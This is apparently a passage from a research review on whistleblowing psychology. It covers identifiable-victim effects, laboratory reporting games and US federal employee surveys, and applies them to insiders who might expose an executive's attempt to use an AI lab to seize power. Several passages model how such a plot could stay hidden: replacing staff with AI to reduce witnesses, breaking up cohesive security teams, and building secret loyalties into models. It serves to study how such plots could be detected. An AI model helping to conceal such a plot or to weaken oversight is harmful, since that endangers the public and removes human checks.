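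Asking people how much they would give to one person before asking about a group can make them more sensitive to the number of people in need. Researchers call this unit asking. Moche and colleagues asked some participants how much they would give to one child before asking about all 20, and these participants offered an average of $90 for the group, compared with $47 from those who heard only about the group. The technique worked whether or not there was a photograph of a child, and it is one of the few in this field that Bekkers and colleagues found to replicate.

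A researcher who suspects a plot might similarly ask what they would risk to stop one person from losing the right to vote or going to prison for criticising the government, and only then consider how many people live in the country. They wouldn't need to imagine anyone in particular. Evidence about Christmas presents may not apply to whistleblowing, but the technique at least addresses a failing that the larger studies did find.

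### How much difference could a victim make?

Suppose that an identifiable victim affects disclosure as much as it affects donations. Suppose also that insiders' willingness to report follows a bell curve, and that those above a certain threshold report. If 30% report when the victims are statistical, the threshold is 0.524 standard deviations above the average.

An effect of r = .05 corresponds to about 0.1 standard deviations when half the people see an identifiable victim and half don't. It moves everyone that much closer to the threshold, which is then 0.424 standard deviations above the average, so about 34% of insiders are beyond it. With r = .002, the shift is 0.004 standard deviations and the share rises to 30.1%. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates, including those from the early experiments, and for a group in which only 5% would otherwise report.

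| Estimate of the effect | Shift in standard deviations | New share if 30% would otherwise report | New share if 5% would otherwise report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, laboratory | 0.59 | 53% | 15% |
| *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Pittsburgh | 0.26 | 40% | 8% |
| Lee and Feeley, average of 41 results | 0.10 | 34% | 6% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.004 | 30.1% | 5.0% |

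If the top row's estimate is right, an identifiable victim would be one of the most important facts about a case. If the bottom row's is right, a company with 1,000 witnesses would see about one extra report. The two lower estimates are based on the most data.

The calculation applies a result about donations to a different act, reporting an employer. Giving away $2 is private, pleasant and free of consequences, while reporting an employer can end a career. The true effect on insiders could be larger than any figure in the table, or there might be none. The calculation shows only that the donation research, taken at face value, gives little reason to expect a large effect.

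Replacing staff with AI can reduce the chance of disclosure far more than an identifiable victim raises it. One witness may be enough to expose a secret plot. If five people know about it and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If an identifiable victim raised each person's chance to 34%, the overall chance would rise to about 87%. But if automation had left only two witnesses, each with a 30% chance of reporting, it would fall to 51%.

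### When the wrongdoer has a name

A power grab has an identifiable culprit even if it has no identifiable victim. For example, an insider who suspects the chief executive of attempting one knows exactly whom they would be accusing.

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested whether identifying wrongdoers affects punishment as identifying victims was thought to affect generosity. People punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. They also reported more anger at the identified wrongdoers, and this anger statistically accounted for the harsher punishment. Small and Loewenstein proposed that people feel any emotion, whether sympathy or rage, more strongly towards a particular person.

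On that theory, anger at an executive could help motivate disclosure at an AI lab, as sympathy for a patient does elsewhere. But the finding comes from the same line of research as the victim experiments and deserves the same caution until someone repeats it with a much larger sample.

Other research suggests the opposite. In *What's in a Name*, Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019) gave representative samples totaling 3,988 Israelis descriptions of an alleged case of sexual harassment in which the accuser and the accused told conflicting stories. Some descriptions gave the first name of the accused or the accuser, and others left them anonymous.

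Readers found accused men and women more credible, more moral and less to blame when they were identified by just a first name than when they were anonymous. In one experiment, fewer readers thought harassment had taken place when the accused was named, and in another, fewer supported taking action.

Naming the accuser brought no such benefit. A woman who said she was willing to go public did worse than one who preferred to keep her name private, and the reverse was true for men. These experiments are closer to an insider's position than the donation studies are, because readers had to decide whether someone had done wrong and what to do about it.

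The two sets of results may differ because of how certain participants were of guilt. Small and Loewenstein's participants were judging wrongdoers, whereas the Israeli readers had to decide whom to believe. Perhaps people feel more anger at a particular person once they are sure of that person's guilt, but give them more benefit of the doubt until then. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies also differ in the type of offence and in what they measured.

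If it is right, early warnings at AI labs are less likely. An employee who notices that the chief executive's account is exempt from logging has ambiguous evidence and a reasonable-sounding explanation for it. The employee also knows far more about the executive than a first name. They may have worked together for years, and the employee may admire the executive or owe them a job. By the time the evidence is strong enough for anger to take over, the plan could be well advanced.

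Staff at other companies also know and like their bosses, so this would not make a power grab unique. But staff can't check a person's intentions the way they can check a false blood test against a second machine.

### Treating people as a group

Whether victims are identifiable may also affect people's willingness to help with wrongdoing or ignore it, before anyone decides whether to report it. Kogut and Ritov cite an unpublished 2003 study by Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristina Diekmann and Charles Naquin, which found that people were more willing to misrepresent things to a group than to an individual. An engineer who builds a secret loyalty into a widely used model deceives millions of users rather than a particular person. If people deceive large groups more readily, executives would find helpers more easily, and each helper would be a potential whistleblower with something to hide. The evidence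 for this is weak because it comes from one unpublished study.

Kogut and Ritov also describe research by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky in which doctors who considered one patient were more likely to order an extra test and to spend time on a direct examination than doctors who considered a group of such patients. Kogut and Ritov report the conclusion that doctors give more weight to personal concerns when thinking of an individual and to general effectiveness when thinking of a group. A lab employee who thinks of the public as a group might similarly ask whether disclosure works in general, and be discouraged by the answer.

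However, thinking of an individual also made the doctors more likely to avoid raising certain troubling issues with the patient. Concern for a particular person can be a reason to keep quiet, and in a suspected power grab, the person the insider knows best is likely to be a colleague.

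## Experiments on the decision to report wrongdoing

Economists and psychologists have also run experiments on the decision to report wrongdoing. In a typical laboratory game, a participant learns that a colleague or manager has broken a rule at other people's expense, and can pay to have the wrongdoer punished. Charity experiments don't require participants to act against a colleague or manager.

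People report in these games even when no individual victim stands out. In one by Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), a manager who was given money to pass on to a charity could instead put it into the company's fund, which also benefited the employee. The employee could report this at a cost, and more altruistic employees were more likely to report.

### A manager who cheats the public

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) created the closest laboratory equivalent of a company that profits at the public's expense. They ran 27 sessions with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six students played the public, and the rest belonged to firms made up of a manager and two employees. To create some loyalty within each firm, the researchers first had its members earn money together by doing sums and guessing whether paintings were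 by Klee or Kandinsky.

Employees then did more sums, which earned money for themselves and for a shared fund. The manager could double the fund by solving at least eight of 12 harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of the six members of the public. Half of the fund went to the manager and a quarter to each employee, so the employees profited from the offence.

Before finding out what the manager had done, each employee said whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. The experimenters then picked one employee in each firm at random and carried out that person's decision.

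Butler and colleagues varied three things between sessions. Some employees would receive $5 for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. Some knew that members of the public could send a smiling, neutral or frowning face to anyone who reported. In about half of the sessions, the public knew that a dishonest manager cost it money, while in the rest it knew only that managers could break the law. Employees always knew about the loss and whether the public knew of it.

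The table shows the share of employees in each group who were willing to report.

| | No reward, no faces | No reward, faces | Reward, no faces | Reward, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss | 19% | 9% | 59% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss | 23% | 18% | 21% | 57% |

Across all the groups, a monetary reward raised the share of employees who would report from 17% to 46%. On the bell-curve model used above for identifiable victims, this is a shift of about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the largest of the early estimates from charity experiments. This supports the prediction that reducing what employees lose by disclosing matters more than naming the victim, although the two figures come from very different tasks.

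The 17% who would report at a loss can't have been trying to rescue anyone, because reporting did not return the public's money. In the decision rule, q was zero, so their motive must have been m, the value they placed on acting rightly, or anger at the manager or resentment of the manager's higher pay. Some people will evidently pay a little to see a rule enforced after the damage is done. The game is much weaker evidence of how far people will go to prevent harm, which is what an insider who suspects a power grab must decide.

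### A public that doesn't know it was harmed

When employees could earn a reward, the prospect of faces raised reporting from 21% to 57% if the public knew about its loss, but lowered it from 59% to 40% if the public did not. Butler and colleagues think employees expected the public to see them as heroes if it knew it had been harmed and as snitches if it did not. Averaging over sessions with and without rewards, they estimate that the faces raised reporting by 16 percentage points when the public knew about its loss and lowered it by the same amount when the public did not.

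This result is less certain than the one about money. Each group had only 20 to 34 employees, and neither of the declines in the table's upper row is statistically significant on its own. The rise to 57% also starts from an odd figure, because a reward had no effect when the public was aware and could not send faces, but at least tripled reporting in the other three comparisons. If that figure was due to chance, much of the apparent benefit of public approval was too.

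A partial repeat of the experiment, with 153 students at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, adds to the doubt. It is described in an earlier version of *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), and all its sessions included rewards. Neither the faces nor the public's awareness affected reporting overall. Butler and colleagues attribute this to politics, because left-leaning students at both universities responded to the faces and right-leaning ones did not. But only about 20 of the roughly 70 employees in Dallas (29%) leaned left.

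The employees who feared disapproval were also mostly wrong, since only 4% of the public's responses were frowns. When there was no reward, 72% of people who didn't know they had lost money sent a smile, compared with 39% of those who knew. Butler and colleagues call this difference puzzling and suggest that some people were just expressing annoyance at losing money.

A power grab in its early stages is a harm that the public has not noticed. In the experiment, the unaware public heard that a manager had broken the law but did not know that this affected them. Similarly, people might hear that an AI company's chief executive has an account exempt from logging and not see how it affects them. An insider who expects that reaction could stay silent despite caring a great deal about the public, whereas someone who exposes false blood tests can expect patients to see at once that they are affected.

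However, a real whistleblower can explain the harm, which nobody in the experiment could do. If the explanation convinces people, the insider then faces an aware public. An insider who doubts they can persuade people could report confidentially to a regulator and avoid the public's verdict. In the experiment, employees facing an unaware public reported most often when there was a reward and nobody could send faces.

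It isn't always obvious which harms count as visible. Butler and colleagues suggest that Americans admire Edward Snowden less than Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War, partly because the harm Snowden revealed was "more diffuse, distant and difficult to quantify". Yet when they asked their students to judge real cases, Butler and colleagues classed Snowden's among those with clearly visible social costs.

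### Loyalty to the wrongdoer

Jones's scheme of moral intensity includes closeness to the victim but not to the person causing the harm. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argued that reporting brings fairness, which requires treating everyone by the same rules, into conflict with loyalty, which means favouring one's own group.

In their main experiment, 142 people recruited online wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then read about seven offences, ranging from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each one. Those who had argued for fairness averaged 4.98, and those who had argued for loyalty averaged 4.47.

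Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 more people, presenting the essays and the ratings as separate studies to make the purpose harder to guess. The gap shrank a little, to averages of 4.67 and 4.30, but remained statistically significant. Neither experiment had a group that wrote about something neutral, so it isn't clear whether thinking about fairness encouraged reporting or thinking about loyalty discouraged it.

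The wrongdoer's identity mattered more than the essays. In the first of these experiments, willingness to report fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.00 for a close family member. The essays made a difference of 0.88 points when the wrongdoer was a relative, but only 0.11 when the wrongdoer was a stranger, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Colleagues fall somewhere between strangers and friends. A junior employee may regard the chief executive almost as a stranger, while a senior researcher who has worked with the executive for years may feel closer to a friend. The people most likely to see a power grab are therefore probably those who feel the most loyalty. In the Santa Barbara game, employees whose teammates had earned them more in the opening tasks, relative to their own performance, were less willing to report, which is a small sign of the same loyalty. Employees with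 stock in a successful AI company owe their colleagues much more than the few dollars that players earned by guessing at paintings.

Loyalty can also favour disclosure. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. An Anthropic employee who reported an executive for training Claude to help concentrate power could also see this as loyalty to the company's own constitution. Fairness does not depend on picturing a victim. The fairness essays were about justice in general, and they raised willingness to report relative to the loyalty essays without making any victim more vivid.

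Waytz and colleagues looked for the same conflict in real decisions by asking 135 people to recall a time when they had, or had not, reported someone they knew. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported rated the influence of fairness at 7.98 and of loyalty at 4.72. Those who had not reported rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. However, people may choose the more flattering principle afterwards to justify what they did.

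In a final experiment, 157 online workers wrote about fairness or loyalty towards their fellow workers, did a short typing task, and then saw a sloppy attempt at the same task that they believed was another worker's. Those who had written about fairness were more willing than those who had written about loyalty to say that this worker had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies (4.36 against 3.72 out of 7). Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, doubt that this counts as whistleblowing, because careless typing is hardly immoral and the questions came closer to measuring punishment.

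### When someone else could report

In the Santa Barbara game, each employee's decision took effect only if the experimenters picked that employee, so no employee could rely on another to report. Outside the laboratory, each witness can hope that another will take the risk, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tests this effect with a game in which one player offers others a share of a sum of money, which they can accept or reject. Only some recipients, the insiders, know how large the sum is, and they can pay to tell the outsiders. If the sum is small, a modest offer is reasonable but looks stingy, and outsiders may reject it, so insiders can protect their own payments by telling them the truth. If the sum is large, the same offer is stingy, and insiders have only altruistic reasons to speak.

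Close to 60% of insiders told the outsiders when nobody else could. When a second insider could also speak, the share stayed about the same if speaking was in the insider's own interest, but fell to 20% if only altruism could explain speaking.

A second insider therefore made the outsiders less likely to learn the truth. If two insiders each have a 20% chance of speaking and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, compared with 60% for a single insider. Choo and colleagues' two-insider game did not test whether the chance per person would stay at 20% in larger groups. If it did, a group would need five insiders before disclosure became more likely than with one.

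The earlier calculation, in which having fewer witnesses made exposure much less likely, assumed that people are equally willing to speak regardless of how many others know. If people are less willing to speak when others also know, replacing some witnesses with AI could reduce the chance of exposure by less than calculated, and the last remaining witness might feel more responsible. But executives could also identify a lone whistleblower more easily, and the game did not include retaliation.

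An insider who doubts that a disclosure would work is closer to the altruistic case than to the cases in which diffusion disappeared, even though a power grab would also harm the insider. In those cases, the selfish benefit of speaking was immediate and clear, whereas for this insider it is small. Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016), in a conference version of the paper, recommended making sure that potential whistleblowers see a benefit to their own group. At an AI lab, that could mean getting staff to think about how they and their families would live under the executive's rule.

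Real insiders may not know who else has noticed a problem. An engineer who finds a strange gap in the logs could reasonably assume that the security team is already dealing with it. Under secrecy, every witness could assume that someone else is handling the problem.

### Do severity and the victim matter?

People in the two main essay experiments by Waytz and colleagues were much more willing to report a fatal stabbing (averages of 6.0 to 6.5 out of 7) than the theft of $1 from a tip jar (3.7 to 4.3). Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran in which actual whistleblowing was also more common when the wrongdoing was more serious, though each of its results drew on only two to six studies.

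Comparing two of the seven offences, robbing a woman of her phone and wallet and embezzling $1,000 from a workplace, comes close to testing whether the victim matters. In all four groups, people were more willing to report the robbery, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, even though the money lost might well be less. A robbery has a particular victim, but it is also frightening and possibly violent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the victim from the effect of the offence's seriousness.

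*Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2025) asked 724 people to imagine being a doctor at an overcrowded hospital that cuts costs and sends patients home too early. This scenario is more like a suspected power grab, because the victims are anonymous, much of the harm is still to come and no one has clearly broken a law. Participants rated the hospital's conduct as quite wrong, with an average of 4.98 out of 6, but the correlation between this rating and whether they chose to disclose the conduct was only .20.

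That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in the decisions. It probably understates the link between moral judgement and reporting, since most participants thought the practice was wrong and their ratings varied little. Still, experiments that measure only moral judgement, including those on distance in time, may be a poor guide to disclosure. If making a harm feel closer led people to condemn it slightly more, the effect on disclosure could be very small.

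Six broad personality traits together explained even less of the variation, about 3%. Honesty and humility did not predict the decision to disclose, though they were a strong predictor in Bartuli and colleagues' game for real money. People's answers to a scenario may therefore be a poor guide to who would disclose wrongdoing when they have something to lose.

Neither set of scenarios varied how soon the harm would come or how close the witness was to the victim. All the doctors read about the same unnamed patients, so the results don't show whether one patient's story would have persuaded more of them to speak up.

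No experiment seems to have varied whether a victim was identifiable and then measured reporting. A small change to the Santa Barbara game could test this. A dishonest manager could take $6 from one of six people instead of $1 from each. The experimenters could draw that person's number either before the employees decided whether to report or immediately afterwards, as Small and Loewenstein did with their anonymous losers. The harm would be equally large, certain and easy to prove in both cases, so only identifiability would differ.

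Such an experiment might need many more people than the original game, which had 206 employees in total. Suppose that 30% of employees would report if the victim had not yet been chosen. If choosing the victim first raised this to 53%, as the largest of the early charity estimates implies, about 70 employees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it raised reporting to only 34%, as Lee and Feeley's average implies, each group would need about 2,100.

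### What a laboratory leaves out

People overstate their willingness to report wrongdoing when the choice has no consequences for them. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared a few studies each of written scenarios, economic games and staged situations where people had to act. More than 60% of participants in the written scenarios said they would blow the whistle, while fewer than 40% did so in the games and staged situations. The types of study also differ in the offence and the participants, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. For comparison, Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, cite reporting rates of 26% at a military base and 39% in the Australian public sector.

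Even the games partly measure intentions, because employees were asked in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. In Santa Barbara only about 8% of managers did, and an employee's decision to report took effect in three of 103 firms. The experimenters also paid participants for only one of the session's four stages, chosen at random, so even if the manager was dishonest, an employee's answer had about a one in eight chance of affecting anyone's pay. Butler and colleagues defend asking in advance by citing a review of earlier experiments, which found no case where an effect appeared with this method but not when people responded to real events.

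A staged situation can be more convincing. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues in which a researcher told students about a sensory deprivation study that had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked them to recommend it to fellow students as "exciting". Participants could report this by dropping a form for the ethics committee into a box in the room. The people at risk were future volunteers, so the students were deciding about harm that had not yet happened. But the experiment had no version in which a particular volunteer was already waiting next door.

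The stakes in all of these studies are tiny, for the victims as well as the witness. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, students could lose $2.50 from earnings that averaged $29, and the public together could lose $6 to each dishonest manager. If the employee risked a career and the harm stayed the same, reporting would surely fall. If the harm also grew to the loss of a country's self-government, the result would depend on how people weigh very large harms, which a game played for a few dollars can't measure.

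The games also remove most of the doubt a real insider would face. The students playing employees in Santa Barbara decided what to do if the manager had definitely broken the law, and a report that took effect always led to a penalty. An AI researcher who notices an unexplained block of computing power can't be sure that anyone has broken the law or that a report would lead to a penalty. The students were also anonymous and went home after an hour or so, so they did not have to face the manager the next morning, look for another job in a small industry or give up shares in the company.

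## Surveys of employees and records of exposed fraud

Surveys of employees lack the control of an experiment, but the people they cover had jobs to lose, unlike the students in these games. The largest come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal agency that hears civil servants' complaints of retaliation and studies the civil service. In 1992 and 2010, it asked federal employees whether they had personally seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and whom they had told.

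The witnesses had mostly seen waste, which harms taxpayers in general. About half of them still told someone who might be able to act. An insider therefore doesn't need an identifiable victim to speak up, at least when this usually means telling a supervisor about a badly run programme.

### What employees say would matter to them

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) gives the share of survey respondents who said that each of these considerations would be important in encouraging them to report something illegal or wasteful. The 2010 survey had 42,020 respondents, about three times as many as the 13,432 in 1992.

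| Consideration | Very or somewhat important | Very important |
|---|---|---|
| The activity might endanger people's lives | 97% | 91% |
| It was serious in terms of costs to the government | 92% | 60% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 90% | 57% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though it cost little | 82% | 49% |
| The recipient would keep the employee's identity confidential | 80% | 53% |
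| The wrongdoers would face punishment | 71% | 38% |
| The employee would have protection from reprisal | 62% (probably a misprint) | 59% |
| Management would recognise the good deed | 34% | 17% |
| The employee could receive a cash award | 16% | 7% |

The 62% figure for protection from reprisal is probably wrong. The individual answers to that item add up to only 77%, but they would add up to 100% if 25.5% of employees had called protection "somewhat important" instead of the printed 2.5%. The 62% figure would then be about 85%.

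The Board concluded that employees care more about whether their agency will act than about what will happen to them. On the corrected figures the gap is small, and slightly more employees called protection very important than called action very important. Answers to a second question, about what would affect employees' decisions if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, support the conclusion better. The belief that nothing would be done was cited by 54%, and fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal by 37%.

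The item at the top of the table is about the severity of the harm and doesn't require an identifiable victim. Bad brakes in a fleet of government vans might endanger people's lives, even though nobody could say whose. The word "might" in the item also covers harm that hasn't happened yet. So the 97% say they would speak up about prospective harm to statistical victims, as well as about a patient with a false blood test. The Board didn't ask which of the two would move them more.

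The Board also did not ask about political harm. An insider who expects a power grab to turn violent could count it as a danger to lives. An insider who knows only that an executive's account is exempt from logging might call that an ethical violation at most. Still, about half of employees said that a serious ethical violation would be a very important reason to report even if it cost the government little. This is some evidence that m, the value an insider places on acting rightly whatever the result, is large in the decision rule.

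The most common worry was about evidence. 74% said that if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, their decision would depend on whether they had enough proof, and 58% said it would depend on whether the matter was serious enough. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations, found that those who had witnessed wrongdoing were more likely to have reported it when they had convincing evidence and when the wrongdoing was serious. A power grab would be extremely serious, but the early evidence for one would be poor.

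### Which kinds of wrongdoing people report

Witnesses' actions are better evidence than their stated values, because almost anyone will say that lives matter. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) gives reporting rates for ten types of wrongdoing in the 1992 survey. It counts witnesses as having reported wrongdoing only if they told someone other than a friend, relative or coworker. The numbers of witnesses below are estimates based on the share who named each type as the most serious wrongdoing they had seen.

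| Most serious wrongdoing seen | Share who reported it | Approximate number of witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating a danger to public health or safety | 78% | 110 |
| Accepting bribes or kickbacks | 78% | 5 |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 59% | 310 |
| Ineligible people receiving funds, goods or services | 56% | 120 |
| Stealing federal funds | 53% | 45 |
| Waste from a badly managed programme | 52% | 840 |
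| Unfair advantage for a contractor or vendor | 46% | 90 |
| Waste from unnecessary or deficient goods or services | 41% | 430 |
| Stealing federal property | 37% | 150 |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 35% | 280 |

The figure for bribery is unreliable because only about five people had seen any. The figure for dangers to the public is more reliable, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and is far above the 48% average for everything else. In many of these cases, the people in danger must have been strangers whom the witness could not single out. If insiders needed an identifiable victim, this category should not have ranked highest.

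This test is imperfect because a danger to health is more urgent and serious than a wasted budget, and some witnesses, such as safety inspectors, report dangers as part of their job. A few may also have had particular people in mind. The Board mentions a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs who could name the veterans he thought were getting poor treatment, and who gave their medical records to members of Congress.

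Only 35% of witnesses reported someone who used an official position for personal benefit. This is the lowest rate in the table and the most worrying for AI labs, because an executive would do the same thing on a larger scale in a power grab. Witnesses were more likely to report this misconduct, and theft of property, when they thought the government had lost more money. Taxpayers bear both losses, so the size of a diffuse harm does seem to influence witnesses, which the charity experiments gave little reason to expect. But these witnesses were judging sums of money, and it may be easier to see that $100,000 is more than $1,000 than to feel the difference between a thousand victims and a million.

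*Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004) found a very different result for safety at a large military base. Employees there were significantly more likely to report mismanagement, sexual harassment and unspecified legal violations than to report stealing, waste, safety problems and discrimination. Perhaps "safety problems" at a base are mostly routine workplace hazards, whereas the federal survey asked about dangers to the public that someone in the agency was tolerating. That is a guess, and the conflict between the two results is a reason not to rely heavily on the 78%.

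The results from the base also don't show that an identifiable victim makes reporting more likely. Sexual harassment and discrimination both usually have a particular victim, who is often the witness, yet employees reported sexual harassment more readily than discrimination. They also reported mismanagement more readily than discrimination, though mismanagement seldom has a particular victim.

How serious the wrongdoing seems may explain more about whether people report it. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011) covered only management accountants' views of financial fraud, but the type of fraud still affected how likely they were to report it. The accountants also considered some types more serious than others.

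### Comparing reporting rates

Overall reporting rates vary so much between surveys that they are hard to use as a baseline for AI labs. Fischer et al. give figures at the low end, 26% for the military base and 39% for the Australian public sector. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* gives a figure at the high end, 65% for US employees in 2011, when 45% said they had observed misconduct in the previous year. Even at that rate, more than 20 million American workers had seen misconduct and not reported it.

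Some of the spread in reporting rates comes from how reporting is defined. In the 2010 federal survey, 35% of witnesses said they had not reported what they saw, but the other 65% included some who had told only friends, relatives or coworkers. Dungan, Young and Waytz, in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), used the same answers but counted as reporters only the 1,764 people who had told someone able to act. Another 1,312 had not reported at all, and 601 had told only people close to them or an unspecified "other". This definition gives a reporting rate of 48% instead of 65%, close to the 50% of 1992.

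Reporting rates can also change a lot within one workforce. In 1983, only 30% of federal employees who had witnessed wrongdoing reported it. Nine years later the rate was 50%, while waste remained the most common complaint. On the bell-curve model used earlier for identifiable victims, that increase is a shift of 0.52 standard deviations, about five times the average effect Lee and Feeley found in charity experiments.

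The Board suggested that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and new schemes for involving employees might have contributed to the rise. The act is a doubtful explanation, because 87% of witnesses in 1992 said their agency had never told them what their rights would be if it retaliated, and those who reported were no more likely to have been told than those who stayed silent. A change in whether taxpayers were identifiable can't have caused the rise.

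### Public spirit and loyalty

Dungan and colleagues grouped dozens of questions from the 2010 survey into 14 factors, such as job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and loyalty, and used all 14 together to predict which witnesses had reported wrongdoing.

The strongest predictor of reporting was "concern for others". Employees scored highly on it if they agreed with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me", or said that making a difference in society meant more to them than personal achievement. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32, which would raise a 50% probability to 57%.

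Some other results, converted in the same way:

| Factor | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32 | 57% |
| Knowing what the agencies that handle reports do | 1.16 | 54% |
| Believing that one's organisation is fair | 1.13 | 53% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 (no reliable effect) | 50% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 47% |
| Wanting anonymity and protection | 0.85 | 46% |
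| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 0.83 | 45% |

The result for concern for others is directly relevant to diffuse harm because the statements used to measure it refer to society, the public and the rights of others in general, not to a particular person in need. An AI researcher would have to think of the victims of a power grab in the same general way. Some people evidently give weight to the interests of an anonymous public, and they report more often. An AI lab that attracts staff who want to benefit humanity might therefore have more potential whistleblowers than an ordinary firm.

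However, employees answered these questions after deciding whether to report, so they may have been justifying their choice. The same may be true of the people Waytz and colleagues asked about past decisions. The effect of loyalty also became marginal when Dungan and colleagues controlled for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing, though concern for others remained a significant predictor.

To deal with the problem of timing, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about all 14 factors before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty significantly predicted how willing people said they would be to report. This addresses the objection about hindsight, but the choice was again hypothetical. When asked to guess what would decide whether someone at their workplace reported, the same workers ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, and put fear of reprisal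 and protection from it near the top. So people may underestimate how much their colleagues care about the public.

Loyalty also depends on who the wrongdoer is, as it did in the laboratory. In the 2010 survey, 62% of employees said they would be likely to report their own supervisor, 68% a political appointee in their agency and 79% a contractor. Working closely with the wrongdoer seems to deter reporting, but high rank alone doesn't seem to, since political appointees often run agencies.

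Using the same survey and a separate experiment with written scenarios, Bergemann and Aven (2023) found in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* that witnesses in more cohesive groups were less likely to report a wrongdoer from their own group but more likely to report an outsider. They attributed the greater willingness to report outsiders to the support witnesses could expect from their colleagues.

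So friendship may not always keep AI lab staff quiet. A chief executive's inner circle may well protect its members. But a security team whose members trust one another might be quick to report a strange request from the executive's office, because they see the executive as an outsider. A leader planning a power grab would then have reason to break up such teams or replace them with AI.

### Why witnesses stay silent

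In 1992 the Board asked witnesses who had not reported why they hadn't, and let them choose several reasons. The most common was the belief that nothing would be done (59%), followed by fear of retaliation at work (33%) and the feeling that reporting was too great a risk (28%). Only 6% said that what they had seen was not serious enough.

The respondents' answers fit better with the prediction that insiders stay silent because they expect to fail or to suffer for reporting. If silence came mainly from indifference to faceless taxpayers, more people might have played down the offence. But the figures probably understate indifference, because "nothing would be done" is more comfortable to write on a form than "I didn't care enough".

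Only 10% of these witnesses thought that nothing *could* be done. As their main complaint suggests, they believed that the people who received their report could fix the problem but would choose not to. At the military base, by contrast, the main reason for silence was the belief that nothing could be done. An employee who suspects an AI company's chief executive might hold both beliefs, since managers may be unwilling to stop the plan and regulators may be unable to.

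In 1992, only 15% of silent witnesses gave lack of evidence as a reason for not reporting, although 74% of employees in 2010 said that proof would affect their decision. Differences between the surveys help explain the gap. They asked different questions, and the Board told employees in 1992 not to count anything they had only read about or heard as rumour, so everyone in that group had already seen the wrongdoing or had direct evidence of it. An AI lab employee with only a suspicion would have answered "no" to the first question and been left out of the figures. The surveys therefore provide little information about the stage at which warning of a power grab would be most useful.

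Fear of reprisal didn't predict who reported in Dungan and colleagues' analysis, but people who attached more importance to anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported. The two measures probably overlap, so the finding about fear needs careful interpretation. The fear has some basis. Among federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report, about a third said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisal, in both 1992 and 2010. The surveys also miss most of the people who lost their jobs, because they go only to current government employees.

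Anonymity helps less when few people know the secret. One inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, told the Board that wrongdoers can often work out who spoke from circumstantial evidence. Another advised against trying to stay anonymous if only a handful of people know about the matter. The second inspector general thought it better for employees to let investigators disclose their names, because the employees could then more easily prove that any later punishment was retaliation. At an automated AI lab, only about a handful of people might know about a plot.

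Employees who report wrongdoing mostly do so internally, which is another reason not to expect half of the witnesses to a power grab to report it in a way that helps. In the 2010 survey, a third of witnesses told their immediate supervisor and a fifth told a more senior one. About 2% went to Congress and 0.6% to the news media. Of the 1,764 people whom Dungan and colleagues counted as whistleblowers, 359 had reported outside their agency's own channels, and 272 of those had also reported internally. The other 87, or 5% of all the whistleblowers, had reported only externally.

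Reporting internally makes sense when the problem is a wasteful programme and the boss would want to know about it. If the boss is the wrongdoer, an internal report may alert them. Most of the disclosures in these surveys were internal, and reports of that kind might do nothing to stop a power grab, or might even help the people behind it.

### Frauds that came to light

Surveys of witnesses depend on what people remember and admit. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from records of exposed frauds and tracing who revealed them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales did this for frauds at large US companies, and Bergemann and Aven cite the 2010 study as evidence that employee whistleblowing is the main way misconduct comes to light.

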